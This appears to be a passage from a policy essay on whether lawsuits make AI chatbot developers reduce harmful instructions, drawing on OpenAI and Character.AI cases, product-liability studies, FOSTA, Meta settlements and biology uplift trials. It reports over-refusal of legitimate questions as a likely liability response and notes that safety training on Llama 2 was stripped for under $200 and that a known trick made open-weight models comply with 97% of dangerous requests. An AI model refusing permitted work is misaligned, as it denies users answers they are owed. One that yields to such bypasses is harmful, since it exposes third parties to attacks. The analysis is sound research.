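The order of events after the Tumbler Ridge shooting suggests that the Canadian government, more than the courts, prompted OpenAI's changes. Ministers met OpenAI on February 24, 2026, and left disappointed. The justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and get better at catching banned users who return. The family of a wounded 12-year-old sued on March 9,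 according to Lethbridge Herald's *Mother of wounded Maya Gebala sues OpenAI over mass shooting* (2026). By then, Canada's AI minister had asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026).

The looser criteria for reporting users to the police predate the shooting's aftermath, since O'Leary dated the work on them to several months before the letter. OpenAI's August 2025 post shows that the company was already banning dangerous users and referring imminent threats to the police. Liability may still have had some influence before anyone filed, because OpenAI's lawyers could no doubt see lawsuits coming.

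Referrals can prevent an attack, but they don't change the answers a user gets from a chatbot before a reviewer notices him. Banning the user stops further answers unless he opens another account.

On April 28, 2026, OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to spot warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation. Families filed seven suits in California the next day, and their lawyer expected to seek more than $1 billion, according to CP24's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gave more detail on May 14. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses improved by up to 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm and by 16% in those about harm to others.

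This is the clearest case of a change that directly affects harmful instructions. The April suits can't have caused it, because OpenAI announced it before the families filed. The Raine suit might have, since OpenAI admitted on the day of that suit that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT improved less in conversations about harming others, which is a little discouraging for anyone worried about weapons, although it could mean that ChatGPT already handled those conversations better.

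### What courts and settlements required

Only one change in the table came from a court, the April 2026 order that kept the alleged stalker's account locked. The judge also told OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to his former girlfriend's lawyers within four days, Bloomberg Government reports. The order restricted one person's access and did not change ChatGPT's answers to anyone else.

The woman alleges in her complaint that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it in August 2025, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. If this is true, an order addressing how reviewers make such decisions might have been more useful than one to lock the account again.

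Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors took effect about two months before the company announced its settlement with Garcia. The ban could have been part of the negotiations, but the terms are largely undisclosed, so there is no good evidence that the company agreed to any safety change to settle the case.

### Other reasons to change

Pressure from regulators is the most serious alternative explanation. OpenAI says it consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about parental controls. Both had unusual leverage in September 2025 because OpenAI was restructuring its business and needed them not to object. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry the same month. Under this pressure, OpenAI would probably have done something for teenagers even if the Raines had never sued.

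Ordinary improvement explains some of the rest. OpenAI had already used the training method that rewards safe partial answers in GPT-5, which it launched about three weeks before the Raine suit. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations* reports that OpenAI also measured a 65 to 80% drop in responses that fell short of its standards, which it credited to another 2025 update.

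The main safeguards against weapon instructions came before the lawsuits. OpenAI was testing GPT-4 for dangerous chemistry before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first filter experiment on weapons of mass destruction in early 2025. Nobody had yet sued either company over weapon instructions. Developers had other reasons to do this work, including fear of a catastrophe and of the regulation that would follow one. They could also foresee being sued, so liability may have influenced them even though no actual lawsuit was necessary.

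Bad publicity is harder to separate from litigation because lawsuits create so much of it. Yu (2025), in *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*, presented the controls to ABC News's audience as coming after the Raine case. If OpenAI acted to protect its reputation, the suit may have harmed that reputation long before any jury could award money.

The lawsuits probably affected the speed of these changes more than their direction. OpenAI said on September 2, 2025, that the work was already under way, but it also announced a 120-day push to launch as much of it as possible that year. The announcement came a week after a widely reported lawsuit, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

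### Cheaper responses

Premise 3 of the argument for deterrence holds only if developers reduce harmful instructions instead of finding a cheaper way to limit what they owe. There is evidence of several cheaper ways, though some predate the lawsuits.

Disclaimers are the simplest change. Character.AI's December 2024 changes included more prominent reminders that its characters are not real, although every chat already had a disclaimer. OpenAI responded to the Nelson suit partly by saying that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

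OpenAI's *Usage policies* also forbid people to use its products for weapons, illicit goods or tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. When OpenAI updated the policies in October 2025, some people thought it had banned medical advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied that "Model behaviour remains unchanged", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice*. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, reads the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) takes a similar view.

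This is very close to what premise 3 rules out, since the user takes on more of the blame and gets the same answers. But PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* points out that an archived copy of the terms from March 2025 contains the same restriction on professional advice, so the Raine suit didn't cause it. The terms also give a developer an argument against Maya, who followed a chatbot's advice about her medicines, but not against Ruth, who was attacked by another user and never agreed to them.

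Arbitration clauses send a user's dispute to a private arbitrator, which keeps it away from juries and mostly out of the news. OpenAI's terms for American users have long included one, with a short period for opting out. A mother who had sued Character.AI told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that the company had forced her into arbitration by citing terms her son accepted at 15. If courts enforced such clauses widely, developers would lose much less from bad publicity.

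OpenAI has expanded into medicine since being sued, rather than withdrawing from the subject as critics of liability tend to fear. It launched ChatGPT Health five months after the Raine suit, and it says more than 250 doctors are helping to improve the product, according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death*. OpenAI evidently thinks health questions are worth the risk of lawsuits. If the doctors make the answers more accurate, people like Maya will be better off than if ChatGPT refused to answer. Character.AI withdrew from a group of customers rather than from a subject.

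OpenAI has also tried to keep damaging conversations secret. It tried to seal the Tumbler Ridge logs, which would have cost far less than retraining a model and prevented much of the embarrassment that makes these cases effective. Secrecy can also be justified. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that such cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling in court. Even the plaintiffs wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but the judge refused because ChatGPT's replies to a user who called herself a minor are central to the case.

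### How to test whether lawsuits made the difference

A before-and-after comparison of one company's answers can't show what caused an improvement. A better study would compare subjects that people have sued over with subjects they haven't, before and after the suits, at developers that were sued and developers that weren't. Suppose plaintiffs sue one developer over drug advice and nobody sues anyone over instructions for forging documents. Researchers send the same questions to old and new models and get these invented results:

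| Developer and subject | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sued, drugs | 30% | 12% | 18 |
| Sued, forgery | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Not sued, drugs | 28% | 20% | 8 |
| Not sued, forgery | 28% | 22% | 6 |

The sued developer's rate for drugs fell by 18 points, but its rate for forgery, over which it was not sued, also fell by 10, a difference of 8 points. At the other developer, the rate for drugs fell by 2 points more than the rate for forgery, perhaps because of press coverage that affected the whole industry. Subtracting those 2 points leaves an estimated effect of 6 points from the lawsuit, a third of the 18-point fall.

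The study would also have to measure over-refusal, or a developer whose model refused every question about drugs would get a perfect score. It should include long conversations, since several plaintiffs allege that the safeguards failed in them.

Researchers would struggle to find a developer unaffected by lawsuits. The law firm Edelson PC (2026) sued Google over its Gemini chatbot in March 2026, and every developer reads about its competitors' cases. The study will underestimate the effect of liability if an unsued company improves because it fears being next, or if the sued company fixes the problem before the plaintiffs file, as OpenAI may have done with long conversations. Researchers could partly correct for this by measuring changes from the date the injury becomes public.

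Regulators and journalists tend to pursue the same company over the same subject at the same time as plaintiffs, which can lead to the opposite error of crediting a lawsuit with changes they prompted. Researchers could separate these effects by studying problems that attracted press coverage but no suit. They could also check whether a developer's answers change after a judge refuses to dismiss a case, since that ruling raises the expected damages more than it changes the underlying facts. Either way, the sample would be small because only a handful of companies make the leading chatbots, and asking each model more questions wouldn't add companies.

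NBC News and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each examined OpenAI's models at one point in time. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models once, and OpenAI's own figures compare its older models with its newer ones. None of these tests compares subjects that drew lawsuits with subjects that didn't, before and after a suit, so they can't show how much of the improvement the lawsuits caused.

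## What liability did to safety in other industries

Other industries have faced lawsuits for much longer than AI developers, and researchers have compared their accident rates, treatments and products under different liability rules. The argument for deterrence assumes that expected damages exceed the cost of safeguards and that companies respond by reducing harm instead of doing something cheaper, and these studies test both assumptions.

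### Cars, small aircraft and vaccines

A company that sells dangerous products may lose customers or get into trouble with regulators even if nobody can sue it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that liability therefore adds little to the safety of many widely sold products.

Polinsky and Shavell draw part of their evidence from small aircraft. American manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents was already falling and should have fallen faster as those costs grew if liability had made the aircraft safer, but it fell more slowly. This trend is weak evidence because much else about flying changed in those years. However, a later study they cite found that strict liability had increased accidents, because it depressed sales of new aircraft and people kept flying older, more dangerous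 ones.

John Graham analyzed car deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found no detectable effect of liability. He also closely studied five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode. He concluded that liability hadn't been necessary for any of the improvements but might have hastened some. The Raine suit seems to have affected OpenAI in much the same way. Speed matters because a safeguard that arrives a year early protects people who would have been hurt that year.

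The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus is the most discouraging example. Lawsuits against its manufacturers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, yet the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that this evidence is far too thin to justify abolishing that body of law. They also think aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. The technology that keeps an aircraft flying also keeps it from crashing, so manufacturers would work on safety even without liability, and vaccine makers had few alternative designs. Lawsuits can also uncover the facts that alarm customers and regulators, so a study that attributes an improvement to publicity may overlook the lawsuit that produced the publicity.

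In a 1983 study, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large firms and found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave designers no clear direction. Executives may misjudge or misreport their own motives, so the first finding calls for caution. The second is easy to believe and could also apply to AI developers, because no court has yet defined a reasonably safe chatbot.

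Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right about cars and aircraft, their conclusion is weaker for chatbots. No US agency certifies chatbots before release the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. They also accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, because its customers have little reason to leave. Exxon's revenue, for example, rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after one of its tankers caused a huge oil spill in Alaska in 1989. Maya, who took a chatbot's bad advice about her medicines, might switch to a competitor. Cole has little reason to switch because he got the help he wanted, and Ruth, whom he injured, was never a customer.

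### What happened when states limited lawsuits

Many US states made it harder to sue, or capped damages, in the 1980s and 1990s. If liability prevents accidents, accidental deaths should have risen in those states compared with the others. Rubin and Shepherd tested this in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), using state death rates from 1981 to 2000 and leaving out motor vehicle deaths. After controlling for income, age, alcohol consumption and other differences, they estimated that the reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. States that limited product liability had death rates about 4% lower than expected.

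The study's explanation is that liability raises the price of things that prevent deaths, such as medicines, safety equipment and doctors' services. When liability falls, people can afford more of them. People may also take more care when they expect less compensation. The study can't show whether either explanation is right.

The result for product liability is also fragile. Death rates may have been falling faster in some states for reasons unrelated to the law. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed for a separate trend in each state, the 4% effect shrank to almost zero. Many of the deaths they counted were from falls, drownings and poisonings, which often involve no defective product, so even a real effect on product safety would be hard to see in these data.

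Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006) attributes about 7,500 additional deaths to the reforms. Requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages was associated with fewer deaths in the study of other accidents but more deaths on the roads. Liability may affect drivers differently from manufacturers and doctors, but results that point in opposite directions are a poor basis for predicting how it would affect chatbots.

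Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied the rule that lets a victim collect full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. Accidental deaths fell after states limited that rule, possibly because people took more care when they could no longer expect a richer defendant to pay. Rubin and Shepherd found no statistically significant effect of the same reform in their main estimate, which left out motor vehicle deaths, but their study of road deaths linked it to an increase in those deaths. We can infer little from these results about an attacker like Cole, who is unlikely to become more careful because a court might make him pay a larger share.

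### Defensive medicine and clearer standards

Doctors who fear lawsuits can treat patients better, or they can order tests and procedures that mainly protect themselves. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) examined elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that adopted reforms directly reducing doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9% relative to other states. Deaths and complications hardly changed, so the extra treatment had apparently done little for patients' health.

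That is good evidence that people respond to liability in ways other than reducing harm. Doctors could order the extra tests because patients and insurers paid for them. Similarly, when a developer makes its model refuse more questions, much of the burden falls on users who needed an answer.

But heart patients may not be typical. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office applied the same method to a broader set of illnesses and found no savings. By 2009, though, it had concluded that limiting malpractice suits would cut national health spending by about half a percent.

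Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied what happened when some states stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted a national standard of care. The change required better care where local practice had been worse than the national norm. Using hospital records and established measures of quality, they found signs that treatment improved after such changes. Capping damages for pain and suffering didn't noticeably worsen treatment.

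Few states changed their standards in a useful way, and quality didn't fall where the new standard arguably allowed worse care. That asymmetry weakens the case that the law was driving quality. Still, the study suggests that a ruling requiring developers to test long conversations, for example, could do more for safety than a larger award that didn't make clear what they had to do.

### Innovation and nervous suppliers

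*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs did more research and introduced more new products when those costs were low or moderate. For the average firm, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect became negative only at very high costs, so the study gives limited support to developers' frequent warning that liability will stop them from building useful products. The firms also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the result. The study measured innovation rather than injuries, so some of the new products may have been no safer.

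The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* raises the possibility that courts are harder on new dangers than on familiar ones. A company would then have less reason to introduce a product that was safer overall but could fail in a new way. One example might be a medical chatbot that gives better advice than its users could otherwise get but occasionally makes a mistake no doctor would make.

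*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) reports that liability had a large effect on companies that had done nothing wrong. Around 1990, after some jaw implants failed and their manufacturer went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices. Patents are a rough measure of progress, and the study doesn't show how many patients went without a better implant.

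AI developers also sell to other companies, including small firms that build health products on their models. A developer that expected to pay for every mistake by those firms might cut them off, as DuPont did with implant makers. The developer would have less excuse, though, because it can change how its model answers medical questions, whereas DuPont couldn't redesign the implants.

### Copyright takedown notices

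Copyright law offers the best evidence on how companies behave when they risk liability for words and pictures. A 1998 US law shields websites from damages for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove material after the copyright owner complains and meet certain other conditions.

Under this arrangement, removing a file is the safe choice even when the complaint looks doubtful. If a complaint has only a 5% chance of being valid and ignoring a valid one would cost the website $30,000, keeping the file has an expected cost of $1,500, which is more than most users are worth to the website.

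In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how providers reacted to complaints under a similar European rule. Its researcher, Sjoera Nas, posted a text from 1871 with ten internet providers, then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented copyright society. The copyright had obviously expired, and the page said so. Seven providers removed the text. The sample was small, but this was an experiment in which the researchers knew the material was lawful.

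*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, 2016) studied complaints on a much larger scale, using a random sample of more than 1,800 from over 108 million removal requests sent during six months of 2013. About 30% were questionable in some way. In about 4%, the material plainly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean roughly 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's search results. The researchers didn't assess whether Google complied, so the 30% isn't a rate of wrongful removal. In interviews for the same project, some companies said they removed material despite doubts because the possible damages were so large.

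Closing piracy sites has had mixed results. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith estimated that two film studios' digital revenues rose by 6.5 to 8.5% after the US government shut down Megaupload, a huge file-sharing site, in 2012. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert followed German internet users after police closed the streaming site kino.to in 2011, and found that piracy fell only briefly. Few users switched to legal services, and the rest spread across more sites. Both closures were criminal enforcement, so they show what happens when a source disappears, not how companies respond to the threat of damages.

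### The 2018 law on sex trafficking

In April 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made an exception to Section 230. The law let victims of sex trafficking sue websites in some circumstances and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Supporters wanted websites to stop carrying advertisements for trafficked people. FOSTA is the nearest precedent for making a developer liable when someone uses its chatbot to commit a crime.

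Craigslist closed its US personals section in March 2018, within days of the Senate's vote and before the bill became law. It said it couldn't take the legal risk without endangering its other services. Most people using the section were looking for dates, and they lost it too. The personals were free, so Craigslist gave up little direct revenue by closing them, whereas checking every advertisement would have been expensive.

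The US Government Accountability Office (2021) found that by March 2021 federal prosecutors had brought one case under the new offence, and no victim had won damages. The threat of liability therefore changed a large company's behaviour almost immediately, with hardly any enforcement. This supports the premise that expected liability can outweigh the cost of acting, but it is evidence against expecting the company to find and remove only what is harmful.

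According to the same report, the market for commercial sex split across many platforms. Some sites moved abroad, and buyers and sellers turned to dating apps, messaging services and social media. Investigators found it harder to gather evidence because foreign sites were less likely to cooperate. However, the FBI had seized Backpage, the leading site for commercial sex ads, under older laws five days before the president signed FOSTA. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law, and no reliable count shows whether trafficking rose or fell.

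In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers about the effects of FOSTA and the loss of Backpage. Of 98 people who worked online, about 72% said their finances had become less stable, and about a third said clients had become more violent. The researchers belonged to a group that opposed the law and recruited through sex workers' networks, so the percentages may not be typical. Even so, the survey identifies a harm that a count of deleted advertisements would miss, the loss of websites that some people had used to screen clients.

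### Lawsuits over social media

Recent suits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have led to more specific changes. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said social media had addicted her as a child (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies*). Both companies have appealed. The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what she saw there (Boies Schiller Flexner, *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*).

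The award was tiny for Meta, but thousands of similar suits were pending. In New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and required warnings and restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots.

Later that month, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with most of the states. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes. Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. The apps will hide like counts and mute most notifications during school hours. Meta must also get better at identifying children who lie about their age. The judge approved the agreement the next day.

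Under Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states, an outside auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the states (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). No known court order or settlement has required nearly as much of an AI developer. Meta had introduced many safety features since 2021, including special accounts for teenagers, but according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), child safety experts and some former employees dismissed them as window dressing. The timing makes it very likely that litigation produced the new limits, though Meta denied wrongdoing (The Star, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*, 2026).

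Fear of a very bad verdict, or of more embarrassing testimony, may have influenced Meta more than the expected award did. Meta had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. The payment itself was probably not what hurt most. Meta puts it at about $18 billion over ten years, and $1.8 billion a year is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Its shares rose 2.3% on the morning of the announcement.

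Most of the terms in Meta's new agreement govern how long teenagers use its apps, not what the apps show them. On content, Meta mainly agreed to maintain and improve its existing standards. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, as saying that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". Limiting time on a chatbot would do little to prevent harmful instructions, because a user could get them in under a minute.

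Meta argues that restricted teenagers "simply move to another" app. It has an interest in burdening its rivals, but the states took the problem seriously enough to address it in the settlement. They will receive about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The Illinois Attorney General's Office says Meta's daily limit will also fall to one hour if its main competitors, including Snapchat, accept comparable terms. It is too early to know whether teenagers are any healthier.

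### Which features carry over to chatbots

A few companies run the most popular chatbots, so plaintiffs can sue the same defendants repeatedly, as they have sued Meta. These companies have more reason to improve their safeguards than a doctor who might face one or two suits in a career, because a better safeguard prevents many future claims. This incentive disappears for a small developer that can close down, or a foreign one that ignores American courts, as some websites did after FOSTA.

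Harm from a chatbot is easier to trace than harm from social media in one respect, because a saved conversation shows what the user asked and what the model answered. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its developer can't simply delete a particular file, as a website can when a copyright owner identifies one. The developer has to change how the model handles a whole class of questions, and can easily block legitimate ones as well.

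Precautions are also easier to measure. A developer can test for both harmful answers and over-refusal, whereas a website that deletes a lawful post may never learn of its mistake. A court that considered both kinds of test result could discourage the careless over-removal that copyright law encourages. But people who are refused an answer almost never sue, unlike people injured by one, so judges will mostly hear about harmful answers.

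Commercial value may decide which subjects developers abandon. Craigslist could drop its free personals at little cost, but OpenAI would lose a great deal by refusing health questions, so people like Maya are more likely to get better answers than to be refused. Questions about guns or illegal drugs probably bring in much less money and cause more embarrassment. A developer worried about suits like Ruth's might refuse nearly all such questions, including the legitimate ones.

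When a third party commits the crime, theory and evidence point in different directions. Polinsky and Shavell's argument implies that strangers need liability more than customers do, because a developer won't lose business over a stranger's injury. But most of the accident and medical studies concern people who wanted to stay safe. FOSTA is the closest test involving people who wanted to break the law, and many of them moved to other websites.

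## Whether people turn to other sources of instructions

After FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage, much of the commercial sex trade moved to other websites. People whom a chatbot refuses may similarly turn to other sources. Premise 4 of the argument for deterrence, that fewer harmful instructions from liable developers mean less harm, depends on whether the information exists elsewhere, whether a model adds anything to it, and whether a refused user looks for it.

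Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how to carry out an attack, and 100 of them would succeed with its help. The chatbot refuses them all. If everyone turns to a search engine and 70 succeed, the refusals prevent 30 attacks. If half of the users give up and the rest turn to the search engine, 35 succeed, so the refusals prevent 65 attacks. With half of the users giving up, the refusals would prevent 50 attacks even if the search engine were as helpful as the chatbot.

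Refusals are useless only if other sources are just as good and nearly everyone who is refused uses them. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave the Florida State University gunman only public facts, but even if so, he might not have found them on his own.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on whether a model adds anything to other sources of instructions comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Taken together, their tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, although the virus they worked with doesn't cause disease.

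The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without any AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about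 a quarter.

The trial can't narrow that range because so few people finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory work involves manual skills that are easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

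The models are now well over a year old, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

The trial is also limited as evidence on premise 4 because it can't show how many people would have given up after a refusal. The researchers paid participants to keep going, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 sessions, so the trial measured what AI adds for people who persist. It also compared AI with no AI, whereas someone whom ChatGPT refuses can try another model. If that model is nearly as good, the person loses less than the trial's estimate implies.

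### Newer models and people with scientific training

Developers have since tested newer models with people who know more biology. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a difficult virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. Plans written with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model contained 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for an earlier Claude model. They were also significantly better than plans written with the internet alone. But nobody produced a complete plan, and making a working virus takes much more than a good plan. The internet-only group also had just six people.

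By June, Anthropic thought that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, assesses the model against two thresholds. The lower one is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached this threshold, though the company calls this a cautious assumption and says certainty is difficult. The higher threshold is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of this because it has few original ideas, shows poor judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch.

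Two chemistry experts whom Anthropic consulted compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero, the score for information no better than a textbook or a simple web search. Anthropic has reasons to understate or overstate that help, since it sells these models and also warns the public about their dangers.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the next version, Mythos 5.2, stayed below the higher threshold. He cites a planning exercise in which graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. He doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* recommends that Anthropic develop new tests with outside groups and commission independent risk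 assessments.

These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial because they involve newer models, better-trained users, and work done mostly on paper. Together, the trial and these findings suggest that models helped beginners modestly in 2025 and now give more help to people with some scientific training, mainly by saving them time. If so, refusing to help with biological weapons prevents more harm than it used to.

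None of these studies tested drug synthesis or ordinary weapons. In those areas, AI could help a beginner much more than other sources if they need someone to explain what went wrong, but it probably adds very little for a question like when a student union is busiest.

### Moving to another chatbot

Leading models are getting harder to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists attempts to defeat its safeguards much better than its predecessor, including in longer conversations, and refuses fewer harmless requests. As such models improve, the effect of liability depends more on whether the people they refuse turn to other sources.

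The Tumbler Ridge shooter may be an example of someone who turned to another source. OpenAI claims, as reported by Bot Mutiny, that she announced a move to another AI model and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. But she may not have switched, and may have used ChatGPT less because she had lost interest in it or already had what she wanted. If she had been sending 1,000 messages a month, she could also still have sent nearly 100 after the fall. OpenAI can't see what a competitor's model told her, although the police may be able to find out from her devices. The company also has an interest in suggesting that any later help came from somebody else.

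Her earlier behaviour suggests the opposite. When OpenAI banned her in June 2025, she opened a second ChatGPT account, although several competing chatbots were free. Perhaps she was used to ChatGPT and would put up with a ban she could get around, but not with answers that were no longer useful.

Switching matters less if the competitors face the same liability. Suppose four chatbots would each tell Cole, the attacker in the earlier example, how to make his weapon. If one starts refusing, he can ask another. If all four refuse, he has to find a website, a book or a model whose developer doesn't worry about American courts. A study of one developer's refusals could therefore find little benefit even if a rule covering the whole industry would prevent many injuries.

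The same fact complicates Ruth's lawsuit over the injury Cole caused her. The developer whose chatbot helped him could argue that he would have got the same answer from the other three, so its own answer made no difference. If courts accepted this argument, each developer could use the others' carelessness as an excuse. Courts may well be reluctant to accept it, because the other three companies never helped Cole and their help would also have been wrongful. But the argument is stronger if he could have found the instructions in an ordinary library.

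### What happened to Paladin's manual

Instructions can remain available after a lawsuit stops their publisher from selling them, as happened with the manual for contract killers in *Rice v. Paladin*. After the appeals court let the case proceed, Paladin settled in May 1999. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Publisher of 'hit man' manual settles lawsuit* (1999) reports that the publisher agreed to pay the victims' families millions of dollars and stop publishing and selling the book. The settlement didn't affect copies already in circulation, and by the end of that month the text was available on at least one independent website.

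The threat of damages therefore ended sales of the book, but the instructions remained available. According to the appeals court, Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies. Nobody seems to have counted how many people later read the text online, or established whether any of them hurt somebody. The lawsuit may have attracted readers who would otherwise never have heard of the book.

The publisher didn't choose to withdraw *Hit Man*, either. Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) quotes Paladin as saying it "had no say" in its insurer's decision to settle. An insurer trying to limit its losses can evidently get a dangerous product withdrawn even when the maker wants to keep selling it.

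It is also hard to know how much the book contributed to crime. Prosecutors showed that the killer had followed its instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of ‘Hit Man’ Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*, but he might have succeeded without them. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Hit Man publisher sued again* describes a later suit by a victim of another alleged user, so the first killer may not have been the only criminal to study the book.

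A developer can withdraw a chatbot more completely than Paladin could withdraw its manual, because users don't have copies of the model. This is no longer true if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download.

### Open-weight models

Developers usually can't monitor how people use open-weight models, so they can't ban a dangerous user or report him to the police. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, but it could not have flagged conversations with a private copy of a model. If liability drives dangerous users to such models, it could make some attacks harder to prevent.

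Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that people who modify a model can weaken its safeguards by accident as well as on purpose. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Some open-weight models barely need modifying, and the two in NBC News's test complied with 97% of dangerous requests when testers used a known trick.

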